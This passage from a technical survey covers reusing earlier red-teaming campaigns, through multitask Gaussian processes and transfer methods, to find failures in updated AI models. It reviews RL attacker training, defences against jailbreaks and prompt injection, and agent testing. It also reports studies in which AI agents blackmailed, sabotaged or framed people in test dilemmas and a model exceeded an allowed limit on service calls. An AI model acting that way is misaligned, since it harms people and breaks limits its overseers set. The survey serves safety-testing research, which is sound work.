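where $Y$ has one column of scores per version, measured from that version's mean, and $K$ holds the similarities between inputs. The inverse matrix removes the agreement that arises only because some inputs resemble each other, and every pair then counts in full, even a near-copy. When scores are noisy, the small differences between near-copies are lost in the noise, so ten near-copies of input A reveal at most about as much about $\rho$ as one noise-free pair.

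Real prompts cluster by topic instead of filling the embedding space evenly, so the loss from unpaired inputs may be smaller than expected from the number of dimensions. A red team can also avoid that loss by resending the old prompts, which it has on record.

### What co-location gains and costs

Co-location is the second remedy. To measure its effect, Hvarfner and colleagues built two sources with a true correlation of 0.8 to the target. They gave the GP eight scores from each source and eight from the target, and varied how many of the target queries reused inputs from the sources. The table shows the results of ten runs per setting on Ackley-5 and Hartmann-6, test functions with five and six inputs.

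| Test function | Co-located queries | Mean estimate of $\rho$ | Runs with a wrong sign | Runs with both estimates within 0.2 of the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ackley-5 | 0 of 8 | 0.11 | 70% | 10% |
| Ackley-5 | 4 of 8 | 0.47 | 40% | 40% |
| Ackley-5 | 8 of 8 | 0.62 | 10% | 60% |
| Hartmann-6 | 0 of 8 | 0.15 | 70% | 30% |
| Hartmann-6 | 4 of 8 | 0.43 | 40% | 50% |
| Hartmann-6 | 8 of 8 | 0.49 | 30% | 50% |

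A run counts as having a wrong sign if the GP estimated a negative correlation for at least one of the two sources. If the signs were coin flips, this would happen 75% of the time, so without co-location the GP did hardly better than chance. The improvement with co-location is large, but the percentages are rough because each setting had only ten runs.

Co-location did not bring the estimates close to the theoretical limit. With eight pairs and a true $\rho$ of 0.8, the smallest possible standard error is 0.10, and an unbiased estimate that precise would usually fall within 0.2 of the truth. The GP's estimates for both sources were that close in only five or six runs out of ten, and they were too low on average. The GP had to fit the kernel, means, scales and noise from the same few scores, whereas the theoretical limit assumes these are known.

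Better estimates of $\rho$ did not reliably lead to better searches. On the synthetic functions and neural-network tuning tasks, the versions with co-location did not consistently beat those without it. Hvarfner and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off with coverage, since each query that repeats an old input leaves one fewer for exploring new ones.

How much this matters to a red team depends on its budget. Fifty co-located queries are 0.25% of a campaign of 20,000 queries but half of a campaign of 100 agent runs. But each one also tests the new version on that input, and the GP can use the change in score to correct the old scores of similar inputs.

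Hvarfner and colleagues chose the repeated inputs at random, but they expect that repeating the highest-scoring ones would help more. This is risky in red-teaming because the developer may have trained the new version on exactly those failures, so the estimated correlation could be too low for the rest of the pool. Selecting a narrow range of old scores also lowers the correlation that testers compute directly from the pairs. If the selected scores have half the standard deviation of the full set, a true $\rho$ of 0.5 appears as about 0.28. A multitask GP fitted to all the old scores can allow for this selection.

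### Ruling out negative correlations

In another example, a one-dimensional target function had two sources, each with a true $\rho$ of 0.8. The GP had five scores from the target and four from each source. In one representative run, it estimated a correlation of 1.00 for one source and −0.95 for the other. Many combinations of correlations fitted the data almost equally well, so small changes in the choice of inputs changed the best-fitting combination substantially.

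The third remedy is to restrict $\rho$ to zero or above, as Swersky and colleagues did. In red-teaming, a wrongly negative estimate would send the search towards inputs that the old version answered safely and away from its known failures. Hvarfner and colleagues argue that nobody would choose a source with a strong negative correlation, and that a few scores couldn't identify one anyway. When they supplied such a source in a tuning task, the restricted model performed best. However, if an update reversed the old pattern of failures, the restricted model couldn't make use of the reversal.

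*An Empirical Study on Ensemble-Based Transfer Learning Bayesian Optimisation* independently supports the rule. Across nine benchmarks, ensembles that allowed only positive weights on the surrogates mostly did better than those that also allowed negative ones.

Testers still can't tell from the restricted model whether a source is useful. When one source was unrelated to the target, the unrestricted model's estimates of their correlation varied widely, while the restricted model's estimates clustered near 0 and near 1. When the estimate is near 0, the model correctly ignores the source, but when it is near 1, the model uses data from an irrelevant old campaign as if they came from the new version.

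It is unclear whether the standard model in the main experiments could estimate negative correlations. Hvarfner and colleagues say in the main text that its correlations can take either sign, but in the appendix they say the correlations are restricted to zero or above. Wrong signs may explain some of the model's poor results, but only if the main text is right. In either case, separate means and scales seem to be the more important correction on the easy functions, because a version with them but no restriction on the sign also caught up with the target-only GP there.

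BoTorch, Meta's open-source library for Bayesian optimization, now applies the restriction by default and gives each task its own mean. It also uses a prior that favours positive correlations, a Beta(2.5, 1.5) distribution with a mean of 0.625. A red team using these defaults therefore assumes fairly strong transfer before it has any evidence from the new version. The documentation recommends standardising each task separately, but the default setting standardises all the scores together, so testers have to standardise by task themselves.

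### Why other studies report gains

Hvarfner and colleagues also found cases where transfer helped. One set of tests tuned seven settings of a neural network, using two sources of 12 scores each that were again linear copies of the target. The corrected multitask GPs had better average ranks than the target-only GP, while the standard multitask GP ranked near the middle of the methods tested. On tuning tasks that were related in less simple ways, the corrected models were among the stronger methods, but no method was consistently best.

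One of those tasks was to find the best mixture of 19 kinds of training data for the 7-billion-parameter (7B) version of Qwen2.5, a language model, using earlier results from the 0.5B and 3B versions. The score was the fine-tuned model's result on IFEval, a benchmark that uses a program to check whether a model followed instructions. The fitted correlation with the 7B model was 0.48 for the 0.5B model and 0.94 for the 3B model. These correlations correspond to equivalent noise of 3.3 and 0.13, so a result from the 3B model was worth about 25 times as much as one from the 0.5B model.

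Models in the same family don't necessarily have a high $\rho$, as the Google models in *ProEval* also showed. However, Hvarfner and colleagues used training mixtures as inputs and scored instruction-following, so their numbers don't show how failures carry over from one version to the next. They also searched a simulated objective drawn from a multitask GP, because training a 7B model for every query was impractical. The simulation had a single $\rho$ for all inputs, which matches the model's assumption.

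The underlying data came from *ADMIRE-BayesOpt* (Chen, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025), which reports finding the best mixture for the larger models more than 500% faster than RegMix, a method that predicts good mixtures by regression. Because the comparison is not with Bayesian optimization on the 7B model alone, the speedup reflects both transfer and the adaptive choice of training runs. The search could also order more runs on the small models whenever these offered enough information for the compute they used. This option is of little use to a red team unless its old version is cheaper to query than the new one.

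Other successes relied on far more source data. *Multiple Adaptive Bayesian Linear Regression for Scalable Bayesian Optimization with Warm Start* (2017), a predecessor of *Scalable Hyperparameter Transfer Learning* (described earlier), used about 750,000 evaluations of a random forest on 30 datasets, with almost 10,000 evaluations on even the smallest. With 29 of these datasets as source tasks, a method can learn what the tasks have in common instead of relying on one estimated correlation. A red team with only one or two old versions has too few source tasks to do this.

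The amount of data is a weaker explanation for the early results of Swersky and colleagues, since the earlier search they drew on for their digit classifier had only 50 queries. But that classifier had just four settings to tune, and they averaged over plausible values of $\rho$, which limits the damage from any single bad estimate. They still noted that the method needs enough observations on the new task to estimate the relationship properly.

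*Input Warping for Bayesian Optimization of Non-stationary Functions* (2014) used the same pair of digit tasks and let the GP stretch or compress each input axis, so that a single length-scale fitted the whole axis better. With this change, multitask search performed far better than a search without old data, and also beat the ordinary multitask GP. Some failures of transfer may therefore come from a poorly fitting kernel, which a better estimate of $\rho$ wouldn't fix.

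Hvarfner and colleagues suspect that published results are too favourable, because studies tend to report successes on carefully chosen sets of tasks and seldom compare them with a search that uses only data from the target task. Red-teaming also differs from most of the successful cases because it has many scores from only a few old versions, very few scores from the new version, and inputs with hundreds of dimensions.

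### Can the search detect bad transfer by itself?

A search could start with the old data and drop it if it proves misleading. *An Empirical Study on Ensemble-Based Transfer Learning Bayesian Optimisation* tested two ways to do this. One removes individual old surrogates that rank the new scores badly, and becomes stricter as the budget runs out. The other switches the whole search between using all the old surrogates and using none, depending on how the prediction error changes. The effect on performance varied, and the paper concludes that this part of the method needs more work.

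The same study shows that a small sample can also hide a useful source. Some of its methods weighted the old surrogates by regression, with a penalty on large weights, and chose the size of the penalty by testing predictions on held-out target scores. Early in the search there were so few scores that the penalty came out much too large, and every old surrogate received a weight of zero. The researchers avoided this by choosing the penalty from past tasks, treating each in turn as if it were new, which a team with only one old version can't do.

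*Monte Carlo Tree Search based Space Transfer for Black-box Optimization* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2024) presents another method, which multiplies the influence of all old tasks by a fixed factor after each new query. With a factor of 0.9, 14% of their initial influence would be left by the 20th query. A bad old task therefore can't mislead the search for long, but a good one loses influence just as quickly. The method also gives more weight to the old tasks whose best inputs lie closest to the target's. Because it ranks the old tasks against each other, the closest one gets a high weight even if none of them is close, and with a single old version the ranking is meaningless.

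*Multi-Task Surrogate-Assisted Search with Bayesian Competitive Knowledge Transfer for Expensive Optimization* (2025) reports an example of negative transfer, in which an existing transfer method called SELF made slower progress than ordinary Bayesian optimization on a task with little similarity to the source task. The paper's own method suppressed the misleading suggestions from the source task and did about as well as ordinary Bayesian optimization.

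## How an update can change which inputs fail

Testers who knew $\rho$ exactly might still draw the wrong conclusion from it, because the correlation is an average over the whole pool. Most inputs in the pool pass on both versions, but red-teamers care about the small fraction that fail.

Take a pool of 1,000 inputs, 50 of which fail on the old version. (The numbers are invented.) The developer trains the new version on these failures and repairs 45 of them, but 20 inputs that used to pass begin to fail. Testers who replay the 50 old failures will find a failure with 10% of their queries, compared with 2.5% for inputs picked at random. But they will reach only 5 of the 25 current failures, because the other 20 aren't on their list. Since 930 inputs pass on both versions, the correlation between the old and new pass/fail labels is

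$$\frac{5\times 930-45\times 20}{\sqrt{50\times 950\times 25\times 975}}\approx 0.11.$$

Replay is four times as efficient as random testing here, and it still misses 80% of the failures.

### Four updates with similar correlations

The table compares this update with three others. To get graded scores, suppose the old scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so the 50 failures are the inputs that score above 1.64. Each repaired input's score drops to 0, each new failure is a randomly chosen passing input whose score rises to 2, and the other scores stay the same.

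| Update | Old failures that remain | New failures | Replay queries that find a failure | Current failures that replay reaches | Pass/fail correlation | $\rho$ of the graded scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every score falls by 0.32 | 25 | 0 | 50% | 100% | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 45 repairs | 5 | 0 | 10% | 100% | 0.31 | 0.90 |
| 45 repairs, 20 new failures | 5 | 20 | 10% | 20% | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| 50 repairs, 25 new failures | 0 | 25 | 0% | 0% | −0.04 | 0.81 |

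Replay finds every failure in the top row and none in the bottom row, yet $\rho$ falls only to 0.81, because more than 900 inputs kept their scores and they dominate the average. By the standards of the earlier sections, 0.81 is a high correlation. It makes an old score as informative as a new query with noise variance 0.5.

The pass/fail correlation separates the four updates better, but it can't fall far below 0 when failures are rare. Even a complete turnover gives only −0.04, which testers can't distinguish from 0 with a small sample. A surrogate for pass/fail data would also use a different number. A GP with a hidden score, fitted to the labels from the update with 45 repairs and 20 new failures, would estimate $\rho$ at about 0.36. The same update therefore has a correlation of 0.84, 0.36 or 0.11, depending on how the testers score the answers.

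Suppose a surrogate for that update has every old score and the correct $\rho$ of 0.84. It predicts that a typical old failure has a 43% chance of failing on the new version, but 10% of old failures still fail. For an input with an average old score, it predicts a chance of about 1 in 2,700, but 1 in 48 of the inputs that used to pass now fail. The surrogate therefore overestimates the failure rate in the region that the developer repaired and greatly underestimates it elsewhere.

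An update can also add inputs to the pool, for example by letting the model accept images, call new tools or read longer documents. For these inputs, $\rho$ is undefined because the old version has no scores on them, and a high correlation on text prompts is no evidence about images. The surrogate's confidence may not reflect the missing scores. If its embedding covers only the text of a prompt, the surrogate makes the same prediction with the same confidence whether a question comes with a harmless photograph or a harmful screenshot.

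### When the worst region becomes the safest

In the table, each repaired input is assumed to end up with an average score. But developers often train a model on the prompts that a campaign found, paired with refusals, so the model may refuse those prompts more reliably than prompts it has never seen. Suppose the 45 repaired inputs drop to −2, among the safest scores in the pool, and the 20 new failures appear as before. Then $\rho$ is still 0.59 over the whole pool, but about −0.63 among the 100 inputs that scored highest on the old version.

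A single value of $\rho$ cannot describe both parts of the pool. A multitask GP with $\rho=0.59$ starts by searching the region where failures are now least likely. Even if the testers fit a separate $\rho$ to each part, the restriction to non-negative correlations that Hvarfner and colleagues recommend prevents the surrogate from representing the reversal. The best available value for the reversed region is then 0, so the surrogate ignores the old failures there instead of steering queries away from them. The loss is modest, and testers usually want a few queries in that region anyway to confirm that the repairs worked.

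In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) built a red-teaming method on this kind of reversal. They used reinforcement learning to train one language model to attack another, with a classifier's harm score as the reward. An attacker trained this way tends to find a few easy weaknesses and keep exploiting them, so they periodically fine-tuned the target to refuse the prompts found so far and restarted the attacker from its original weights. The old prompts no longer earned a reward, so the new attacker had to find different ones. The variety of the prompts kept growing for about five rounds.

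They then compared targets fine-tuned on each attacker's prompts. A target fine-tuned on the ordinary attacker's prompts still failed on 31.28% of the adaptive attacker's prompts, while one fine-tuned on the adaptive attacker's prompts failed on 0.07% of the ordinary attacker's. The targets were small, with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, but the results show that an old campaign's prompts can stop working after a repair while nearly a third of a broader campaign's prompts still succeed.

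OpenAI saw similar cycles in a much larger system. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacking model and its targets against each other. The attacker's success rate dipped whenever the target learned to resist a strategy, and the attacker then switched to another. OpenAI has used successive versions of this attacker to train every production model since GPT-5.2. For those models, a surrogate of the previous version's failures partly describes failures that OpenAI has since trained away.

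### How far a repair spreads

How much accuracy an old surrogate loses depends on how many inputs the update affects besides the ones it repairs. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) distinguishes between refusing particular wordings and avoiding the harm however someone asks for it. It recommends reporting the gap between the success rates of known and novel attacks. A wide gap would suggest that a repair covers little more than the wordings in the training data.

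Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a narrow repair. The test used fictional dilemmas that tempt an AI agent to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 30 million tokens of similar dilemmas in which the model behaved well reduced misbehaviour on the test only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the model also reasoned about its values reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples reduced it to about 1%. But training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits.

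A very different dataset contained 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. Training on it improved the test result by the same amount, and the resulting model also did better in a broader audit. The released models show a similar contrast. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the artificial dilemmas, which brought its blackmail rate close to zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. A red team that reused the old dilemmas on Sonnet 4.5 would have found almost no failures, but that would not have shown that the model was safe elsewhere.

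Other repairs also protect against many kinds of attack that were left out of training. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 to resist prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material that an agent reads. They kept the stronger half of one set of attacks out of training, along with several datasets and the entire field of agentic coding. The model's resistance rose above 50% on these unseen tests, with a high of 89%. Because the improvement was uneven, the old attacks would become less useful at different rates in different areas.

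*AttentionSwitch* (2026), a defence that adjusts a small number of a model's attention heads, generalised even further. After training on only plainly worded harmful requests, it rejected 96.4% of attacks on average. Adding handwritten and computer-optimised jailbreaks to the training data raised the average only to 96.6%.

Fine-tuning a model on known failures can also fix others, but how many it fixes depends on more than the training data. Yun and colleagues took 1,024 prompts that an ordinary attacker had found against a small Qwen model and used them to fine-tune several other models. Llama-3.1-8B then resisted 99.7% of the test attacks, while Qwen2.5-14B resisted only 61.9%. A red team that knows which failures were used in training therefore still has to test how much else changed.

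A repair can also change how a model responds to requests that needed no repair. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B complied with at most 3% of harmful requests after training on 256 safety examples that contained only a refusal. As the number of examples rose to 2,048, its compliance with harmless requests that look harmful fell from 48% to 16%. With examples that gave only the reason for refusing, compliance with the harmless requests stayed above 70%. Some spillover is useful for a surrogate, because when the scores of similar inputs change together, testers can use one new score to help estimate the others.

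### Where new failures appear

If an older model and its successor are tested on the same prompts, their failure rates give a minimum for the share of the successor's failures that are new. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* tested both generations of each model on the same 726 prompts. Claude Sonnet 3.5 gave harmful answers to less than 3% of them, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 19–20%. Even if Sonnet 4.5 failed on every prompt that Sonnet 3.5 had failed on, at least five in six of its failures would be new, so replaying only Sonnet 3.5's failures would have missed them. For GPT-4o and GPT-5, the same calculation gives at least three-quarters. Different numbers of raters judged the two generations, so stricter judging may explain part of the rise.

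In other cases, the changes were concentrated in a few categories:

- Google trained Gemini 2.5 to refuse fewer harmless requests. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that the resulting safety losses were mostly minor or false alarms, and that they came almost entirely from explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful content.
- *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) tested three successive releases of Gemini 2.5 Pro. In categories such as physical violence, the latest release tried to persuade users to cause harm about 50 percentage points less often than earlier ones. The versions available through Google's interface changed twice while the researchers were designing the test.
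- *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) compared GPT-5 with OpenAI's earlier o3 model. Safety improved by 9 points on requests with both harmless and harmful uses and by 10 on malicious ones, but the paper also notes a small regression on malicious requests about illicit activity.

Training for ability can create failures too. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on tasks where breaking a stated rule earned more reward than any permitted solution. One task limited the model's calls to an outside service. The share of runs in which it gained by exceeding that limit rose from 12.5% to 70.8%, while its permitted work also improved. Violations appeared even in cases where the original model had shown none. However, one group of nine such cases had only 36 attempts, or about four each, and four attempts will miss a one-in-ten failure about two-thirds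 of the time. Some of these failures may therefore have been rare before training rather than absent.

Shen also tested a penalty for breaking the rules. On the task with the limited allowance, the penalty eliminated the profitable violations. The protection carried over only partly to a new kind of task. When the training covered only software validation and the test was a resource-allocation task, violations fell from 45.2% with ordinary reward training to 27.4% with the penalty.

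An update meant to fix failures can increase their total number. *Learn from Your Mistakes* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on secure code covering 110 kinds of weakness raised the number of vulnerabilities in its code from 30 to 58 in a test covering 40 kinds. The paper's own training method reduced the number to 26. Updates unrelated to safety can have a similar effect. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on two harmless datasets raised the average harmfulness of an older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, from 1.18 to 1.38 with one dataset and 1.61 with the other, on a scale from 1 to 5.

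New tools and formats have also exposed gaps in safety training. Anthropic's safety data for training the Claude 4 models was nearly all ordinary chats. Kutasov and colleagues think this was enough for models that people used mainly for chat, but not for agents. Behaviour on the dilemmas improved faster when the training chats included descriptions of tools and more varied standing instructions, even though the model never needed the tools. A surrogate built only from chat failures would have had no data on the agentic failures that this training missed.

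### Can old scores predict new failures?

If an update lowers safety a little everywhere, the new failures should be inputs that nearly failed before, and graded old scores would help identify them. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested a similar idea on five updates of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They asked whether low confidence in the old version's correct answer predicted that the new version would get the question wrong. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen new mistake ranks as riskier than a randomly chosen answer that stayed correct, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

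The old model's confidence scored between 0.74 and 0.84 on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions. It scored between 0.54 and 0.68 on school mathematics, and between 0.44 and 0.64 on HumanEval, a programming test. The HumanEval figures are rough because each update produced only 10 to 17 new mistakes on that test. In a sixth comparison, between Llama 2 and the much stronger Llama 3, the score on MMLU-Pro was 0.30, so the new mistakes tended to be on questions that the old model had answered confidently.

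These tests measured ability, and confidence in an answer isn't the same as a harm score. But red-teamers mostly judge free-form answers, which are more like programming answers than multiple-choice ones. Near-misses are a reasonable place to look for new failures, but a search limited to them will probably miss many.

### The gap in the old campaign's record

A good red-teaming campaign makes this problem worse because it concentrates on inputs that fail. In Lee and colleagues' editing search of the Bloom pool, nearly 40% of the queries caused a failure. Such a record gives a surrogate plenty of data on the old failures but very little on the inputs that passed.

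In the 1,000-input example, suppose the old campaign made 100 queries and found 40 of the 50 failures. The other 60 queries covered about 6% of the inputs that passed. If the 20 new failures are spread evenly over all the inputs that passed, only about one of them was scored in the old campaign. The campaign covered the old failures much more densely, but about 36 of the 40 it found no longer fail after the update.

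The GP's variance gives some protection because it stays high far from the tested inputs. An acquisition function that gives weight to uncertainty will send some queries there, while a greedy one may never do so. However, the variance depends on distances in the embedding. Yun and colleagues found that prompts from earlier attack methods could have widely spaced embeddings and still fall into a few categories of harm. For example, one attacker kept rewording requests for somebody's home address. A surrogate fitted to such prompts could have low variance even for kinds of harm they don't cover.

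Testers lose even this protection if they pass on only the old surrogate's mean and not its posterior covariance. Tighineanu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a function of one variable, with all the source data to the left of zero and all the target data to the right. The source surrogate's predictions on the right are only guesses, but the new surrogate's uncertainty estimates there are too low.

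Passing on the covariance as well corrects the overconfidence, but it can't supply the missing scores. In a campaign like Lee and colleagues', only the initial random queries represent the whole pool, and theirs numbered 50 out of 20,000. A red team that expects to reuse its data could spread more random queries through each campaign, but it would find fewer failures in the current one.

### Surrogates that allow for local change

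One way to represent a local repair is to model the change itself:

$$f_{\text{new}}(x) = f_{\text{old}}(x) + d(x),$$

where the difference $d$ is a GP with its own kernel. This is the model behind the better version of the old-posterior prior described earlier. Before any new queries, it implies a positive correlation between the versions, the same for every input if each function has a constant variance. As new scores arrive, $d$ can become strongly negative around the repaired failures and stay near zero elsewhere. The model can therefore learn that the old worst region is now the safest without discarding the old scores for other regions.

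In the running example, input A scored 0.3 on the old version, and the old surrogate predicted 0.14 for the similar input D. If the testers send A to the new version and A scores −0.7, then $d$ is −1.0 at A. If the correlation of $d$ between A and D is 0.9, the prediction for D drops to $0.14-0.9=-0.76$. If the correlation is 0.1, the prediction drops only to 0.04, and D remains a good candidate.

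The length-scale of $d$ therefore describes how far the repair spreads. This distance varied so much in the studies above that testers can't safely set the length-scale in advance. They could estimate it by resending some old failures, along with rewordings of them and different requests from the same category. $d$ needs its own kernel because, if it uses the same kernel as the old objective, apart from its overall variance, the model reduces to an ordinary multitask GP with a particular task matrix.

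Testers can also save computation by fitting the old surrogate once and then refitting only $d$ as new scores arrive. By Tighineanu and colleagues' formulas, with 1,000 old scores and 50 new ones, each refit takes about a twentieth of the computation needed to refit everything together. But testers can then no longer use the new scores to correct the old surrogate's kernel settings if these were wrong.

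A more flexible approach lets the correlation itself vary. *Gaussian Process Regression Networks* (2011) starts from the same mixture of hidden functions as the multitask GP, but makes each weight a function of the input, drawn from its own GP. If $a_{tj}(x)$ is the weight of hidden function $j$ for version $t$, and the hidden functions have variance 1, the correlation at input $x$ is

$$\rho(x)=\frac{\sum_j a_{\text{old},j}(x)\,a_{\text{new},j}(x)}{\sqrt{\sum_j a_{\text{old},j}(x)^2\;\sum_j a_{\text{new},j}(x)^2}}.$$

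The correlation between the two versions can be close to 1 for one category of harm and negative for another. But even with only two versions and two hidden functions, there are six unknown functions to estimate, because the four weights are also functions. The posterior has no exact formula either, so fitting the model requires an approximation such as the one in *Scalable Variational Gaussian Process Regression Networks* (2020).

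The number of queries is the bigger obstacle. Even a rough estimate of a single $\rho$ can take 20 co-located queries, so estimating one for each of ten categories would take 200, more than many agent campaigns could run. A difference function adds only one unknown function, so it is more realistic when queries are limited.

A red team that works with the developer can improve on both models, because it can find out which failures went into the safety training. Before sending any queries, it could give $d$ a negative mean near the prompts that caused those failures, then use the queries it saves on inputs that the old campaign never tested.

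## What tests on successive versions of autonomous agents show

Since at least 2018, researchers who test simulated cars and robots have used the failures of earlier versions to find failures of later ones. Their agents are neural networks that steer a vehicle or move a robot's joints, and most of their surrogates are not GPs. A simulator can run the same agent millions of times, so these researchers can measure how often it really fails, which red-teamers of language models can rarely do.

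### A failure predictor trained on weaker checkpoints

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, tested agents that had learned by trial and error in a simulator. Some drove a car and failed if it hit a wall, while others kept a humanoid robot standing and failed if it fell. The input was the track's shape or the robot's starting pose, and each query was one episode, a run from start to finish. After about 275,000 training episodes, a typical humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes. Random testing would need more episodes than training did to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall.

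These were too few failures to fit a surrogate, so Uesato and colleagues used the training records. Earlier checkpoints (copies of the agent from partway through training) fail much more often. They trained a neural network to predict failure from the input, the stage of training and the amount of random noise in the agent's actions. They left out the beginning of training, when the agents failed at nearly everything, and kept the last 150,000 driving episodes and the last 200,000 humanoid ones.

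To search for a failure, the researchers drew 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random poses and ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted chance of failure. If the agent passed, they drew a new set. The table gives the average number of episodes needed to find one failure, showing the lowest, median and highest averages among five agents.

| Search | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
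| Random inputs | 200 / 1,000 / 2,700 | 60,000 / 110,000 / 180,000 |
| Replay of training failures | Replay found none | 9,000 / 10,000 / 220,000 |
| Failure predictor | 3 / 5 / 11 | 19 / 33 / 56 |

For the humanoid, the predictor also cut the time for a search from 77 hours to 6 minutes, or to 76 minutes including training the predictor. With a tenth as many candidates per draw, the median rose to 23 episodes for driving and 173 for the humanoid, but this did not change the conclusion.

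Replaying past failures was much less reliable. It was about ten times faster than random testing for the median humanoid agent, but one of the five agents had learned to handle every pose that had made it fall in training, so replay found no failures in that agent and the researchers had to go back to random poses. The driving agents had trained on harder tracks than those in the test. Fewer than 20 of the tracks they had failed on could occur in the test, and none of those caused a crash. The predictor had learned from the same training history and still found new failures within a few episodes. An agent can learn to handle the particular cases it failed on and remain weak on similar ones. In that case, a surrogate should do better than replay.

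### Why the ranking of inputs can carry over

Uesato and colleagues explain the transfer with a simplified model in which the chance of failure is a product,

$$f(x,v) = g(x)\,h(v),$$

where $g(x)$ is the difficulty of input $x$ and $h(v)$ is the weakness of version $v$. Under this factorization, an update multiplies every input's chance of failure by the same number. If one track makes the old version crash 20% of the time and another 2%, a version that is ten times safer will crash on them 2% and 0.2% of the time. The order of the inputs doesn't change, and the search uses only the order, so testers can get $h$ badly wrong without harm.

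The weaker version also provides more failures to learn from. In 100,000 episodes, a version that fails once in 1,000 produces about 100 failures, while one that fails once in 100,000 produces about one. If a predictor needs a certain number of failures to learn $g$, it can learn it 100 times faster from the weaker version.

This assumption is very strong. It makes the failure probabilities of the two versions proportional, so their task correlation $\rho$ is 1, as in the linear copies that Hvarfner and colleagues used. An update that fixes failures on some inputs and causes failures on others violates it. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the factorization doesn't hold exactly, and that the method is insufficient if the new failures look nothing like the old ones. Their network could in principle learn that performance had improved more on some inputs than on others, because it was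 also given the stage of training.

Later checkpoints were not always safer, even within a single training run. When the researchers measured the failure rates of 50 humanoid checkpoints, the rates rose as well as fell, so the last checkpoint could not be relied on to be the safest. For the humanoid searches in the table, they tested the checkpoint they had identified as safest using their method.

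### Failure rates from a predictor that may be wrong

Testers who choose inputs because they are likely to fail can still estimate the failure rate in ordinary use if they weight each result. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of input $x$ in use, $q(x)$ the probability that the testers choose it, and $c_i$ equal 1 if query $i$ fails and 0 otherwise. The importance-weighted estimate from $n$ queries is

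$$\hat P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,c_i.$$

If the testers choose an input ten times as often as it occurs in use, a failure on it counts for a tenth. The estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average over many repetitions of the campaign, as long as every input that can make the agent fail has some chance of being chosen. This is true even if the predictor is wrong, because the predictor only affects which inputs are chosen, and the results come from the agent itself.

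A good predictor makes the estimate more precise. Uesato and colleagues prove that the variance is lowest when $q(x)$ is proportional to $p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$, where $f(x)$ is the true chance of failure, and they use the predicted chance in place of $f(x)$. An input that is 100 times as likely to fail as another, and equally common in use, is therefore chosen ten times as often. To be within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time, they needed 750 driving episodes instead of 11,000, and 15,000 humanoid episodes instead of 510,000. Measuring the humanoid's failure rate still took hundreds of times as many episodes as finding one fall.

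A bad predictor can make the variance very high. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1% of inputs are of a type that failed on the old version, and testers send them 90 of their 100 queries. The other inputs get the remaining ten. On the new version, 10% of the first type fail and 0.1% of the others do. The true failure rate is therefore about 0.2%, and half of it comes from the other inputs. In 99 campaigns out of 100, the ten queries find no failure and the estimate is around 0.1%. In the remaining campaign, a single failure with a weight of 9.9 raises the estimate to about 10%. The average over many campaigns is correct, but a team that runs only one will almost certainly report about half the true rate.

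Uesato and colleagues give two reasons why this was less of a problem in their tests. A predictor trained on weaker agents tends to overestimate the chance of failure, and their humanoid predictor's estimates moved towards 50% for poses unlike any in its records. Neither tendency helps when an update causes failures on inputs close to ones the old version handled safely.

They also propose running random testing and predictor-guided testing side by side as a safeguard. If the random half finds at least several failures, the testers use its ordinary failure rate. Otherwise, they use the weighted estimate. In the worst case, this takes twice as many queries as random testing alone. The reported rate will still be too low if the random half finds nothing and the predictor misses the same failures.

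The idea also works for finding failures. A red team can alternate between a search that uses the old surrogate and one that starts afresh. Reaching any given result then takes at most twice as many queries as the fresh search would need alone. This limits the damage from negative transfer without the team having to detect it, which is difficult with few queries. The drawback is that when transfer works, half the queries still go to the slower search, so each search gets only 50 of 100 agent runs.

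### Systems that improve and systems that merely differ

*Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation* (Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) studies a harder kind of search, in which an adversary disturbs the agent's surroundings at every step. In one example, the adversary controls a pedestrian and tries to make a car hit them. The earlier red-teaming campaign produces a network $Q_i(s)$, which estimates how useful each possible disturbance is to the adversary in situation $s$.

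They distinguish between new systems that improve on the old one and new systems that are comparable to it. An improved system no longer has some of the old failures, and those that remain are likely to be where the earlier search found them. Comparable systems are about equally competent but behave differently, so a sequence of disturbances that makes one fail may not make another fail, even if the underlying weakness is similar.

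Their method, which they adapted from an existing algorithm called A2T, combines $k$ old solutions with one that it learns afresh:

$$Q(s) = w_0(s)\,Q_{\text{fresh}}(s) + \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i(s)\,Q_i(s).$$

The attention weights $w_0,\dots,w_k$ add up to 1 and depend on the situation, so the search can rely on an old solution in one part of the road and ignore it in another. A multitask GP with a single $\rho$ cannot do this.

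The fresh solution covers cases where none of the old ones works well. *Few-Shot Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Scenario Similarity Learning* (2024) uses a method without one. It approximates the new vehicle's performance as a weighted average of several known vehicle models, with positive weights that add up to 1. If all the known vehicles handle a scenario safely, any such average predicts that the new one will too, so the approximation can't represent a new kind of failure.

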